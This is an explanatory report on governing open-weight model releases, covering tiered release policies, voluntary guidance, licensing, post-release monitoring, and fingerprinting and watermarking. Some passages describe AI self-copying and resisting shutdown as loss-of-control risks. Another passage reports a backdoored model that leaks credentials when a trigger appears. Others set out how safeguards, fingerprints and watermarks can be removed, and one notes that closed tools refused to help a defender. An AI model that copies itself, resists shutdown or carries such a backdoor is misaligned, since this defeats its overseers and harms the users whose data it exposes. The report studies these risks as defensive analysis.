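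A yellow-zone model may be tolerable only because access is limited to vetted security firms. Publishing the weights at the end of a staged release removes that restriction, and the risk may no longer be tolerable. The developer should therefore publish them only if the earlier stages have produced something that lasts, such as a better-trained model, evidence that the risk was smaller than feared, or defenders who have fixed their systems.

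Like DeepSeek, Tse and colleagues don't treat approval for one release channel as approval for another. They say a developer should test the affected parts again after certain changes, including changes to how the model is released, its training data, its architecture or the tools it can use.

### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

The framework's worked example is GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in stages in 2026 because the model's skills could help both attackers and defenders. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, and Z.AI then widened access and opened the API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

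Releasing the model in stages made sense given its strong hacking skills, because security partners can find weaknesses in important software and get them fixed before attackers have the same tool. But these stages mostly show how the model behaves with its safeguards on, so they can't replace a worst-case test.

The account comes from Z.AI, whose employees also helped write the framework. It is one sentence long, gives no test results, partner names or zone, and does not say what finding would have kept the weights private. The case shows that a developer of a leading open-weight model can wait before publishing, even in such a competitive market. It is much weaker evidence that the checks could have stopped the release, since each stage led to the next.

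The American company Thinking Machines Lab wrote about the same problem in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026). Tse and colleagues cite it, among other works, in support of opening access gradually, so that the developer and defenders can watch how people take up the model at each step. Gradual access works best for harms that show up quickly. A few weeks of restricted access might reveal that a model helps people break into networks, but probably not that it helps with a biological weapon, which takes much longer to make and hardly anyone attempts.

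### Who has to prove what

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, also propose release in tiers, but they think developers should open advanced models only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate the risks effectively. DeepSeek's policy has roughly this rule at L3, but at L1 the company releases the model unless the assessment finds a problem.

Test results are often inconclusive, so the decision to publish can depend on which kind of evidence a developer requires. For example, a model might do badly on a biology benchmark, but the testers might suspect that someone with better data could get better results from it. A developer that requires evidence of safety before publishing would have to wait and test further, while one that withholds weights only when there is evidence of danger could publish.

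Both rules have drawbacks. If the burden is always on the developer, universities and small companies may be unable to publish harmless models because they can't afford to prove the models are harmless. Özcan and colleagues largely avoid this problem by limiting their proposal to advanced models. They found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, and they argue against treating such different models alike. But if the burden is on whoever suspects danger, a developer can benefit from not looking hard for it. Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, since people may notice that a model is dangerous only after someone has misused it.

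They also want bodies other than developers, such as government AI safety institutes, to help set the thresholds. Without a common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta published the weights of its most advanced series of models in 2025 without a public assessment against its safety framework, which did not commit the company to publishing one. Meta has since written a second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Tse and colleagues cite as a developer's acknowledgement that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are still underdeveloped. This is a reason for developers to be more cautious before release, because they can't rely on detecting their mistakes afterwards.

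### One model through both schemes

Suppose a developer's model is weaker than the best open-weight models in biology and manipulation. It is better than them at hacking but behind the leading closed models, and it matches the leading closed models in the skills that could lead to loss of control. The table shows the model's DeepSeek tiers and one plausible set of zones from the framework by Tse and colleagues.

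| Domain | DeepSeek tier | Possible zone | Reason for the zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | L1 | Green | The model crosses no early-warning line, even after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | L1 | Yellow | It crosses a yellow line that stronger open-weight models have already crossed |
| Hacking | L2 | Yellow | It can carry out parts of an attack unaided, but rarely a whole one |
| Loss of control | L3 | Yellow | It can copy itself when told to, but can't keep the copies running |

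Under DeepSeek's policy, the requirements for the strictest risk domain apply to the whole release, because everyone downloads the same file. That domain is loss of control, so the developer has to keep the weights private unless it can show a safety margin there. The L2 result in hacking adds three conditions of its own, and an unacceptable risk in any domain would stop the release.

In this example, no single domain determines the decision. Three of the four domains are yellow, so the developer should restrict or stage the release, but a red result in any domain would suspend it.

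The tiers and zones don't match because the tiers compare a model with other models, while the zones measure its risk. Manipulation is L1 but yellow, since a model weaker than the best open-weight model can still be harmful. Loss of control is L3, the highest tier, but the leading closed models may be far from the red line, so a model could equal them and still be well short of it.

Two committees could both follow the policy and still disagree about the margin. Suppose the model copied itself to another machine in three out of ten tests when the testers told it to, but never unprompted. One committee might conclude that the margin is wide, because the model has no tendency to copy itself unprompted and the copies soon stop working. The other might conclude that there is hardly any margin, because someone adapting the model could train in that tendency and supply better tools.

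The earlier steps also require judgement. If the best closed model managed four copies in ten, the difference could easily be chance, yet it might decide between L2 and L3. The developer also has to choose which leading closed models to use as references, and could reasonably include or exclude a restricted model such as Anthropic's Mythos. Excluding it lowers the bar for L3, so more models face the strictest rule.

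Separate tiers can also miss the added risk from a combination of traits. A model that is good at hacking and inclined to resist shutdown is more dangerous than the two separate results indicate, because it could use its hacking skill to resist. The developer would have to consider this in the red-line analysis.

Under both schemes, a careful developer would probably keep the hypothetical model's weights private at first, offer the model to a few partners and test it further with its refusals removed. But a hosted service is least clearly a safe alternative when the risk is loss of control, since the danger may come from the model itself and not from its users. If the model crossed the red line, the zones could require the developer to restrict development as well as release.

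### Relative tiers and stronger rivals

A model's relative tier can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose DeepSeek has one model that scores 65 on a hacking test and another that scores 82.

| | Best open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier of the 65-point model | Tier of the 82-point model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 60 | 80 | L2 | L3 |
| September | 70 | 90 | L1 | L2 |

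The weaker model needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval in March but not in September, because a rival has published something stronger by then. The stronger model also no longer has to show a safety margin. DeepSeek's own releases can have the same effect. If it publishes the 65-point model in March, that model becomes the best one available for download, and a successor with 64 points is L1.

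Under relative tiers, the least careful developer partly sets the standard for everyone else. If one company publishes a dangerous model without testing it, every company that uses relative tiers may then publish a slightly weaker model under its ordinary procedures.

The argument for relative tiers is that they reflect how much difference withholding a model would still make, since it protects few people once a stronger model is available for download. The tiers also focus expensive analysis on models that would add something new.

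Some parts of DeepSeek's policy also don't depend on rivals. The red lines are supposed to stay fixed, and DeepSeek records how much each release adds to the cumulative risk. However, the press accounts describe a red-line analysis only for L2 and L3. If the best open-weight model had already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would still be L1, and only the general estimate of residual risk could prevent its release. DeepSeek could close this gap by comparing models in every tier with the red lines at fixed intervals, much like the periodic reviews that Tse and colleagues recommend.

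### Limits without numbers

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Cheng considers quantifying the safety margin one of the problems the whole industry still has to solve. Without a minimum margin, a committee under pressure could accept almost any distance from the red line, and outsiders would struggle to show that the decision was wrong.

But there are good reasons not to use a number. A benchmark score depends on the tools, the prompts and, as with gpt-oss, the number of attempts. A limit of 40% on a test also gives the developer a reason to train its model to score just below that. And today's best test may be far too easy in a year, so a number in a policy could soon be out of date. Tse and colleagues also prefer an overall judgement. They add that residual risk is more uncertain for open-weight models because nobody knows how long the safeguards will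 last.

A developer could partly address both concerns by setting new criteria before it tests each model for release. It would write down which tests it will run, which safeguards it will remove, how many attempts it will allow and what result would make it withhold the weights. It could choose harder tests for the next model. The committee would still have to use judgement, but it couldn't change the limit after seeing the score.

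Vague limits can be a problem for supporters of openness too. A company that wants to sell access to its best model could keep the weights private and cite safety, and outsiders could not check. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek's users abroad might get the most capable models only through its API. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to another company could not use a hosted model to process them.

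### The developer as its own judge

Most, perhaps all, members of DeepSeek's ethics committee work for the company. They include managers and people from the teams that built the model or will turn it into a product. Outside experts attend only when the committee invites them. Liu doubts whether AI companies will keep safety commitments they set for themselves, especially when these conflict with commercial interests.

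Secrecy makes the problem worse, because DeepSeek records the safety margin for an L3 model internally and has not promised to publish the full analysis. ChinaTechNews expects that some organisations abroad may therefore have to retest the models before using them. Özcan and colleagues make the broader criticism that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows its safety framework or whether the framework works.

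In DeepSeek's favour, its staff know the model best and can test it before anyone else has access. Separating the evaluators from the release team gives the evaluators some protection, although both groups answer to the same management. DeepSeek also let Concordia AI assess its model independently, and some of the results were unflattering. Under the December policy, DeepSeek also states its reasons with each release.

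Publishing the weights makes it easier for outsiders to repeat some tests and compare the results with the developer's claims. A developer that understates a published model's capabilities therefore risks being caught, which gives it a reason to be honest.

But this check comes after the decision. If outside researchers find a month later that the margin never existed, they can embarrass DeepSeek and may improve its next decision, but other people will already have downloaded the weights. For L3 models, where a mistake would be most serious, an outside assessment is most useful before release. DeepSeek could give an independent group the weights, let it try to remove the safeguards, and wait for its findings before the committee votes. According to the press accounts, the policy allows this but doesn't require it.

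## What does voluntary guidance ask, and of whom?

DeepSeek can write rules for its own ethics committee, but not for a platform that hosts its model or a company that fine-tunes it for clinics. Several outside bodies have written guidance for some or all of these parties, though none of it is legally binding. The Partnership on AI spent about a year developing the most detailed division of duties.

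### How the Partnership on AI's guidance grew

In October 2023, the Partnership on AI published the first version of its guidance, which was for developers, and invited comments. Many of the comments were questions about others in the value chain.

On 11 April 2024, the organisation held a workshop with GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* reports about 1.6 million AI projects on the platform, so GitHub was helping to write duties for platforms like itself. According to the same text, one reason for the exercise was that policymakers often understand hosted services better than open collaborations, in which no single company controls the whole chain.

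Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang published the results that July in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. They set out a grid of fifteen practices and four parties: developers, adapters, hosts and application builders. For each practice, the grid shows who is mainly responsible and whose role "merits exploration". They call this an initial consensus.

Srikumar and colleagues give the example of an open-weight image model that people use to make sexual images of real people. The developer can screen the training data, and both the developer and the adapter can add filters. The host can remove models designed to make such images, the application builder can detect the images and let people report them, and social media platforms can limit their spread. But Srikumar and colleagues also cite studies in which responsibilities went unmet in chains this long.

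Srikumar and colleagues also distinguish misuse from reckless use, which comes from ignorance or bad judgement. The company that weakened its medical chatbot by fine-tuning it was reckless in this sense. They want product-safety policies to cover such cases as well as deliberate harm.

In November 2024, the Partnership on AI turned the grid into a checklist for open release.

### Pairing capability with release type

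Developers who use the guidance start with two questions: how capable is the model, and how will people get access to it? The Partnership on AI offers three levels of capability:

- Specialised models do one narrow task with little potential for harm, such as generating music.
- Advanced models include chatbots, image generators, voice imitators and some scientific models.
- Frontier models go significantly beyond the current state of the art.

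A developer whose model fits two levels should choose the higher one. The guidance also distinguishes four types of release: open access, a restricted service, closed development and a limited research release. Each combination of level and release type has its own set of practices. After a major update to the model, the developer should repeat the process from the start.

Monitoring expectations can differ greatly between models. For a specialised model with open weights, monitoring is optional and may mean no more than reading users' comments on GitHub. For a frontier model on a restricted service, the Partnership on AI includes continuous monitoring among the minimum practices, along with criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model.

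For frontier models, the Partnership on AI advised developers to start with restricted access and consider publishing the weights once they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. These models may have abilities that nobody has tested enough in real use, so the risks are uncertain. On a restricted service, the developer can still step in if something goes wrong. The Partnership conceded that the weights could still leak or be stolen under restricted access.

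Parts of this advice have become dated. A model can count as frontier if it meets some of four criteria, including the ability to take actions in the real world instead of only processing information. That ability was unusual in 2023, but in late 2026 all the leading open-weight models work as agents, so a strict reading would have developers offer every one of them through a restricted service before releasing the weights. Moonshot and Z.AI did offer their newest models as services before they published the weights. But the Partnership on AI never defined how much confidence a developer needs before moving past the restricted stage, and Srikumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds that would weigh against open release.

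The November 2024 checklists also don't cover the release of a frontier model's weights. One covers open release of advanced models, and the other two cover frontier models on a restricted service or inside a company.

### The fifteen practices

In its checklist for open release, the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) sorts the practices by whether they prevent harm, detect it or respond to it. The last column lists limits that the Partnership on AI concedes.

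| Group | Practice | Primary party | Secondary party | Conceded limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent | Choose and filter training data | Developer | Adapter | Nobody can be sure of finding everything harmful in a very large dataset |
| Prevent | Test for safety and misuse, with outside help | Developer | Adapter, application builder | Tests are expensive and may miss some kinds of misuse |
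| Prevent | Mark AI-generated content | Developer, application builder | None | Users can run the model without the marking, and no robust method exists for text |
| Prevent | Give others guidance and safety tools | Developer | Adapter | The developer can hardly ensure that anyone follows the guidance |
| Prevent | Publish a licence that forbids harmful uses | Developer | None | Enforcement is difficult, and users may switch to less restricted models |
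| Prevent | Moderate hosted models | Host | None | Review before upload suits constantly changing projects badly |
| Prevent | Add safety measures for the particular use | Adapter, application builder | None | Small organisations may lack the resources |
| Prevent | Release in stages | Developer | None | The weights may leak during an early stage |
| Prevent | Build durable safeguards into the model | Developer | Adapter | Research is at an early stage, and people can modify the model |
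| Prevent | Add digital signatures or "fingerprints" | Developer | None | Determined people may remove them |
| Detect | Monitor misuse and user feedback | Developer, application builder | Adapter | Developers and adapters see little of what others do with the model |
| Detect | Set up channels for reporting incidents | Developer, host, application builder | Adapter | People have to know about the channels and be willing to use them |
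| Respond | Penalise violations | Host, application builder | None | Penalties reach registered uploaders better than downloaders |
| Respond | Plan for incidents and for retiring a model | Developer, host | Adapter | The developer cannot retire systems that others have built |
| Respond | Agree on standards for transparency reports | Developer, host, application builder | None | Use on private machines may be impossible to report |

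Ten of the fifteen practices are preventive, and developers have a primary role in eight of those. Once the weights are public, the developer's remaining duties are to monitor, receive reports, plan and publish what it knows. It has no role in penalising violations, because that requires suspending accounts or removing files, which the host or application builder controls.

Under the checklist, hosts could review a model's documentation, judge whether its developer tested it properly, handle complaints and decide which licences are clear enough to act on. They can do this after someone complains or before they accept an upload. The Partnership on AI is wary of checking everything beforehand, partly because a host that approves each model may start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform. Hosts that also run models for customers can and should monitor those models directly.

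Adapters are a secondary party for seven practices but a primary party for only one, adding safety measures for the particular use. That practice matters a great deal for the medical chatbot. The company that fine-tuned it should have tested its own version and tried to preserve the original safeguards. That company had no clear role in the 2023 guidance.

The checklist's wording is softer than the table suggests. It says developers "can" test their models before release and "could" release them in stages, while hosts "should" enforce their terms. The frontier checklists separate minimum practices from recommended ones, but the open-release checklist doesn't. A developer could therefore skip most of the preventive practices and still claim to have followed the guidance, and that claim would be hard to disprove.

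The checklist is cautious because it has to suit a university as well as Meta, and because several of the practices depend on techniques that don't work reliably yet. A firm requirement to build tamper-proof safeguards would in effect forbid open release. But any developer can publish decent documentation and an address for reporting problems, since neither is expensive or experimental. The checklist would be stronger if it required both of every developer.

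### Guidance for those who run the model

In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published a joint paper for organisations that run open-weight models themselves. Its main warning, as Markovic (2026) summarises it in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, is that these organisations may have to supply the security controls that a closed provider would otherwise handle. The paper sorts the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types.

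Microsoft and Nvidia recommend that organisations check a model's cryptographic signature before testing how it behaves, because someone may have altered the model between its release and the download. A valid signature confirms that the file matches the one its publisher signed. If a model has no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk.

An experiment by the security company ProjectDiscovery shows why behaviour alone is poor evidence. Its researchers used an open base model, a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to train a small model with a hidden backdoor. When they ran it inside a coding tool, it leaked the project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have noticed nothing.

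A signature shows that nobody changed the file after the publisher signed it, but not that the publisher is honest. Each derivative also needs a new signature, because fine-tuning produces a different file. The checklist makes signing the developer's job and gives no role to adapters, whose files most need checking.

### What standards bodies ask

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The draft guidance has seven objectives for developers: anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for managing that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, manage it before deployment, respond to misuse afterwards, and be open about all of this.

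Most of these objectives make sense for open weights, but two change. Protecting a model from theft matters only until the developer publishes the weights, although a theft before then could undo a staged release. Responding to misuse is much harder when the developer can't change or withdraw published copies. The second draft gave open-weight developers more help in applying the practices and gave roles to others in the supply chain. NIST's draft still covers less than the Partnership on AI's guidance, since it is about misuse and offers little to the company with the medical chatbot.

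In China, the standards committee TC260 has revised its AI Safety Governance Framework every year. Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, added finer risk categories and principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026.

Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to write shared rules for open models, tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. They attribute this to version 2.0 in their text but cite version 3.0 in their bibliography, so it is unclear which version their summary follows. The concern predates version 3.0. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (October 2025) had already noted growing worry in China about the abuse of open-source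 models.

TC260's advice is less detailed than the Partnership on AI's, but it may have more influence on the leading open-weight developers. Most of them are Chinese, and a state committee is harder for them to ignore than an American non-profit. DeepSeek's plan to publish documentation and licence terms covering its four kinds of harm closely matches TC260's advice.

### An alliance for open models

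In July 2026, Nvidia and dozens of other companies and organisations founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open security tools. Its founding statement, Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, accepts that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, and calls for rigorous evaluation and clear rules against malicious use. But it places no specific duties on members. Its most concrete requests are for governments to treat open models as defensive assets and avoid blanket restrictions on them.

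The statement supports this with a recent break-in at Hugging Face. Closed AI tools blocked the company's attempt to investigate because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, examined more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and contained the attack. This is a good example of what a defender gains from having the weights, but it is only one case, and it was chosen by an alliance whose founder sells the chips that such models run on.

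A week later, the alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is closer to a duty. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* says organisations would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI agents. The exchange would warn those affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice. Members would have deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participants would also have to keep detailed records of what went wrong. SAFE was still a draft open for comment in early September.

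SAFE suits open weights better than most reporting schemes because the organisation running the agent can report, and it has the logs that the developer lacks. It would miss anyone who runs a model to do harm. Membership is another weakness. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent when the alliance launched. The founding statement doesn't list DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.AI as partners either, even though it uses Z.AI's model as its main example.

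### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have published open-weight models, and SpaceX's AI division plans to publish the weights of its Grok models.

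These commitments concern how a company runs itself, so they can apply to an open-weight developer until it releases a model. An outside auditor could check whether the company removed the model's safeguards before testing it, and whether anyone had the power to stop the release. That would help with the problem of developers judging their own models. Audits and board meetings do nothing about copies already in circulation, and the accord binds the hosts and adapters who handle those copies only if they have signed it.

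Opinions differ on how much the signatures matter. Webindia123 (2026) ran the headline *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Can a licence make the duties bind?

A developer can try to make guidance binding through the model's licence. A use-restricting licence lets anyone download the model but forbids certain uses, such as harassment or weapons development. The developer can require people to accept the licence before downloading the weights, and can take legal action against those who violate the terms.

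Many supporters of open source object on principle to licences that forbid certain uses. Under the OSI's definition, a model with such a licence isn't open source, even if the restrictions are worthwhile. In practice, the terms are often vague, and a product that combines several models may have to satisfy several conflicting lists of forbidden uses. Criminals will ignore the licence, and careful companies that obey it may also avoid legitimate uses near the boundary. The Partnership on AI adds that users may move to models with fewer restrictions, which would reduce investment in the safest ones.

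*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argues that guidelines without a licence are even harder to enforce than licences. Ethical principles can shape norms, but a licence gives the developer a legal claim. A licence can be useful without stopping every criminal, because a company with assets and a reputation has reason to obey it, and a host that receives a complaint has clear grounds for removing a model.

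A licence can influence a firm that sells a product under its own name, but it has almost no effect on an anonymous user with a private copy. Its effect on firms depends on enforcement, and usually only the rightsholder or its agent can sue. Few developers will pay for lawsuits over a model they gave away, and the Partnership on AI suggests that someone may need to fund these lawsuits. Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that the original restrictions don't reliably survive when people upload derivatives, so later users may never see them.

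A developer could also list prohibited uses in the documentation and keep an unrestricted licence. This would follow TC260's advice and keep the open-source label. The developer would lose the legal claim, but that matters little if it never intends to sue.

### Membership, procurement and law

An alliance can bind only companies that want to remain members. It could expel a company that hid an incident, and that company would lose some reputation and access to other members' reports. But a strict alliance also gives companies a reason not to join, and the companies that stay out are often the ones whose behaviour matters most.

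Procurement may be stronger, because a customer can refuse to pay. A hospital could require signed files and a fresh safety test after every round of fine-tuning, and a government could write the same conditions into all its contracts. But open weights are often free, and someone who downloads a model for free has no contract with the developer that could include such conditions. Procurement therefore mainly affects application builders, adapters who sell their versions, and hosts that charge for running models. It could have caught the medical chatbot, since the clinics were paying customers, but it wouldn't affect an adapter who gives away a model for making sexual images.

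The remaining route is to write the guidance into law. The Partnership on AI wanted its framework to inform the EU's Code of Practice, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. A law would also cover developers who never signed anything, if they do business where it applies.

Lawmakers can't simply copy the existing text, though. A regulator can't enforce a practice that a developer "could" adopt, so someone has to decide which practices are compulsory and for which models. Lawmakers also have to account for the last column of the table. A voluntary checklist can include a plan for retiring a model, with the caveat that the developer can't retire other people's copies. No open-weight developer could comply with a law that required retiring those copies.

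## What can a developer observe after release?

The Partnership on AI's checklist gives developers a leading role in monitoring misuse, and European law requires some of them to do it. Post-market monitoring means gathering information on a model's use and effects after release. Because downloaded copies send no data back to the developer, this monitoring depends largely on other people's records and publicly available evidence.

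In spring 2025, CAISI held three workshops on monitoring AI systems already in use, with more than 200 people from companies, universities and government. It also reviewed 87 papers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sort the findings into six kinds of monitoring: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society. Most of this is much easier for someone who operates the system and can inspect it, and one participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

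### Six sources of information

| Source | Who holds the data | What it can reveal | What it misses | Privacy cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's hosted service | The developer | Requests, answers and banned accounts | Every copy that runs elsewhere | High, because people or software read conversations |
| Other hosts' logs | Each company that runs the model | Amount of use and, if the host looks, patterns of abuse | Private machines | High, because logs can identify customers |
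| Download counts and public derivatives | Platforms such as Hugging Face | Interest in a model and what adapters publish | What people do with the files; unpublished derivatives | Low, because most of it is public |
| Forums and code repositories | Anyone who reads them | Jailbreaks, recipes for removing safeguards, complaints | Closed groups and people who keep quiet | Moderate, if someone builds files on named posters |
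| User and incident reports | Developers, hosts and public databases | Harms that somebody noticed and reported | Harms that nobody connects to a model | Moderate to high, because reports may describe victims |
| Outside research | The researchers | How derivatives behave in tests; samples of real use | Whatever the researchers can't obtain | Low for tests, high for collected conversations |

A developer can observe the most detail on its own service. To avoid reading individual conversations, it can summarise patterns across many of them, as Anthropic does with its Clio tool. Clio's designers, cited by Rao and colleagues, describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Clio also can't establish a user's intent with certainty. A request for a convincing fake bank letter might come from a fraudster or from someone who trains bank staff to spot fraud.

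Other hosts have similar records, but the developer learns from them only if the host monitors use and shares what it finds. Workshop participants reported that logs are often scattered across many machines and hard to put together. The law may forbid a host to share personal data without consent, and the host's contracts with business customers may forbid sharing anything. Removing names doesn't always make the data anonymous, since the times and details of someone's activity can identify them. A host could instead send the developer monthly totals of blocked requests, sorted by kind. This would reveal much less about customers, but the developer couldn't check how the host had sorted the requests.

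A developer can easily get download counts, but they are hard to interpret because one downloaded file can serve thousands of people, while an automated system may fetch the same file every night for a single user. Public derivatives are more useful because the developer can download and test them. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, but it doesn't seem to be routine. A workshop participant pointed out that people can fine-tune models to produce sexual images of children, and that many organisations don't look for this.

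Incident reports depend on someone noticing the harm and knowing that a model was involved. A patient who gets dangerous advice from a clinic's chatbot sees the clinic's name and probably never learns which company trained the original model. Public incident databases each have their own inclusion criteria, and one participant said that current efforts depend heavily on news coverage. A small harm to each of thousands of people may never appear in them, because no single case looks serious.

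Outside researchers can test a derivative without anyone's permission. If they also collect real conversations, they face the same privacy problem as a host. Rao and colleagues cite an analysis of a large public collection of chatbot conversations, which found that software for detecting personal data mostly missed sensitive material in sexually explicit stories.

Rao and colleagues mainly record the obstacles that practitioners and earlier papers report. They don't measure how much misuse any of these sources would reveal, and there is no obvious way to do so for open-weight models, because nobody has a complete count of misuse to compare with.

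### Inferring misuse from a hosted service

A developer that also offers its model as a service can treat the abuse it sees there as a clue to how people misuse downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues recommend using abuse of comparable closed services in the same way, along with early warnings shared between developers and hosts. For example, if users banned from the service often tried to write fake letters from banks, the developer can assume that some people with downloaded copies are trying it too. It can then test how well the model writes such letters without its filters, and warn the banks.

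This works for discovering kinds of misuse, but not for estimating how common they are. In an invented case, a service blocks 900 attempts at fraud and 100 attempts to write malware in one month. It would be natural to conclude that fraud is nine times as common among people who use downloaded copies. But malware writers tend to have the skills to run a model themselves. If 90% of the fraudsters use the service and only 10% of the malware writers do, the totals look like this, counting one attempt per person:

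| | On the hosted service | On downloaded copies | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Malware | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The proportions among downloaded copies are the reverse of what the developer sees. The developer can't correct for this because it doesn't know the 90% and 10% figures.

The inference also fails when the downloaded copy has been modified. Someone may have used an adapter to train it for a task the hosted version does badly, so nobody tries that task on the service. Accidents caused by such changes are easy to miss too. The original model behind the clinics' chatbot would have shown no sign of the problem on the developer's service. The Clio paper likewise warns that patterns from one AI system may not hold for others with different abilities and users.

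A fall in observed abuse is especially ambiguous. If the developer improves its filter and blocked requests drop by half over the next month, some users may have given up, and others may have downloaded the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that a policy of closing access to open-weight models moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern, and does not by itself solve it. That worry is reasonable, although moving can take time and money, and some people won't do it.

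### Tracing a derivative to its base model

The easiest way to trace a derivative's origin is to read its page, since uploaders often name the base model. If they don't, an investigator who has the file can compare its weights with those of likely base models. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative stays much closer to its base than to a separately trained model. Tse and colleagues also mention work on a searchable atlas of public models, which could help to find derivatives whose pages lack useful information.

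Developers can plant a fingerprint in a model to help investigators who, as is often the case, can't get the model file and can only send requests to a website. Before release, the developer trains the model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt that nobody would type by chance. If an unknown model gives that answer, it probably descends from the developer's. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version in which the prompt combines random secret text with the plain instruction "FINGERPRINT". In preliminary experiments, fingerprints planted with earlier methods did not reliably survive extensive fine-tuning, perhaps because the secret prompts were too short. The new fingerprint reportedly did survive, and it took little data and computing power to add.

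Earlier ownership marks had mixed results. *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (2023) hid a mark in the small gap between a model's full-precision weights and their quantised version, but further training easily removed it. The mark in *Turning Your Strength into Watermark* (2023) was still detectable after fine-tuning, with a p-value below 0.05. That is decent evidence about one suspicious model, but a threshold of 0.05 would work poorly in a search for unknown ones, because it would produce about 100,000 false matches among two million unmarked models.

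Researchers have also looked for fingerprints in ordinary writing. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses 19 models, including several from the Llama and Qwen families, and tasks such as explaining a concept, telling a story and rewriting a passage.

All these methods identify the model, but not the person who changed it or uses it. A planted fingerprint also becomes less useful once its secret prompt is known, because someone adapting the model can then train the answer away. Tse and colleagues accept that people can defeat such techniques with some effort, but argue that the techniques still make anonymous misuse harder.

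### Watermarks in generated text

When investigators have only a piece of text, such as a fraudulent email, they need a mark in the text itself. A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a separate sampling program picks one, favouring high scores. In a common kind of watermark, this program uses a secret key to label a random part of the vocabulary "green" at each step and raises the green tokens' scores slightly. A reader notices nothing, but the finished text contains more green tokens than chance would produce. Someone with the key can count them and calculate how unusual the number is:

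z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green tokens, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, about 50 tokens would be green by chance. If 80 are green, z is about 4.9, which would happen by chance less than once in a million texts.

A developer can make the sampling program on its own service favour green tokens, but people who download the weights use their own sampling programs. For an open-weight model, the preference for green tokens therefore has to be in the weights. In November 2024, the Partnership on AI wrote that embedding watermarks in language model weights was "not technically feasible". This was too strong even then, since researchers had already published ways to do it. One of them is distillation, in which researchers train a copy of a model to imitate the original's watermarked output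 until the copy favours green tokens by itself.

It is difficult to keep a watermark detectable after someone changes the model. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested several watermarks in Llama 2 7B by modifying the model in ways that are common on Hugging Face and generating 100 texts of 200 tokens with each version. The table shows how many of these texts the detector recognised when it was allowed to flag 5% of unmarked texts by mistake. GaussMark adds small random changes to some of the weights and later checks whether a text fits them. Merging combines the weights of two models, in this test the watermarked model and the original without a watermark.

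| Change to the model | Distilled watermark | GaussMark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantising to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half of the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merging in equal parts | 50% | 68% |
| Merging, with the original dominant | 4% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
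| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

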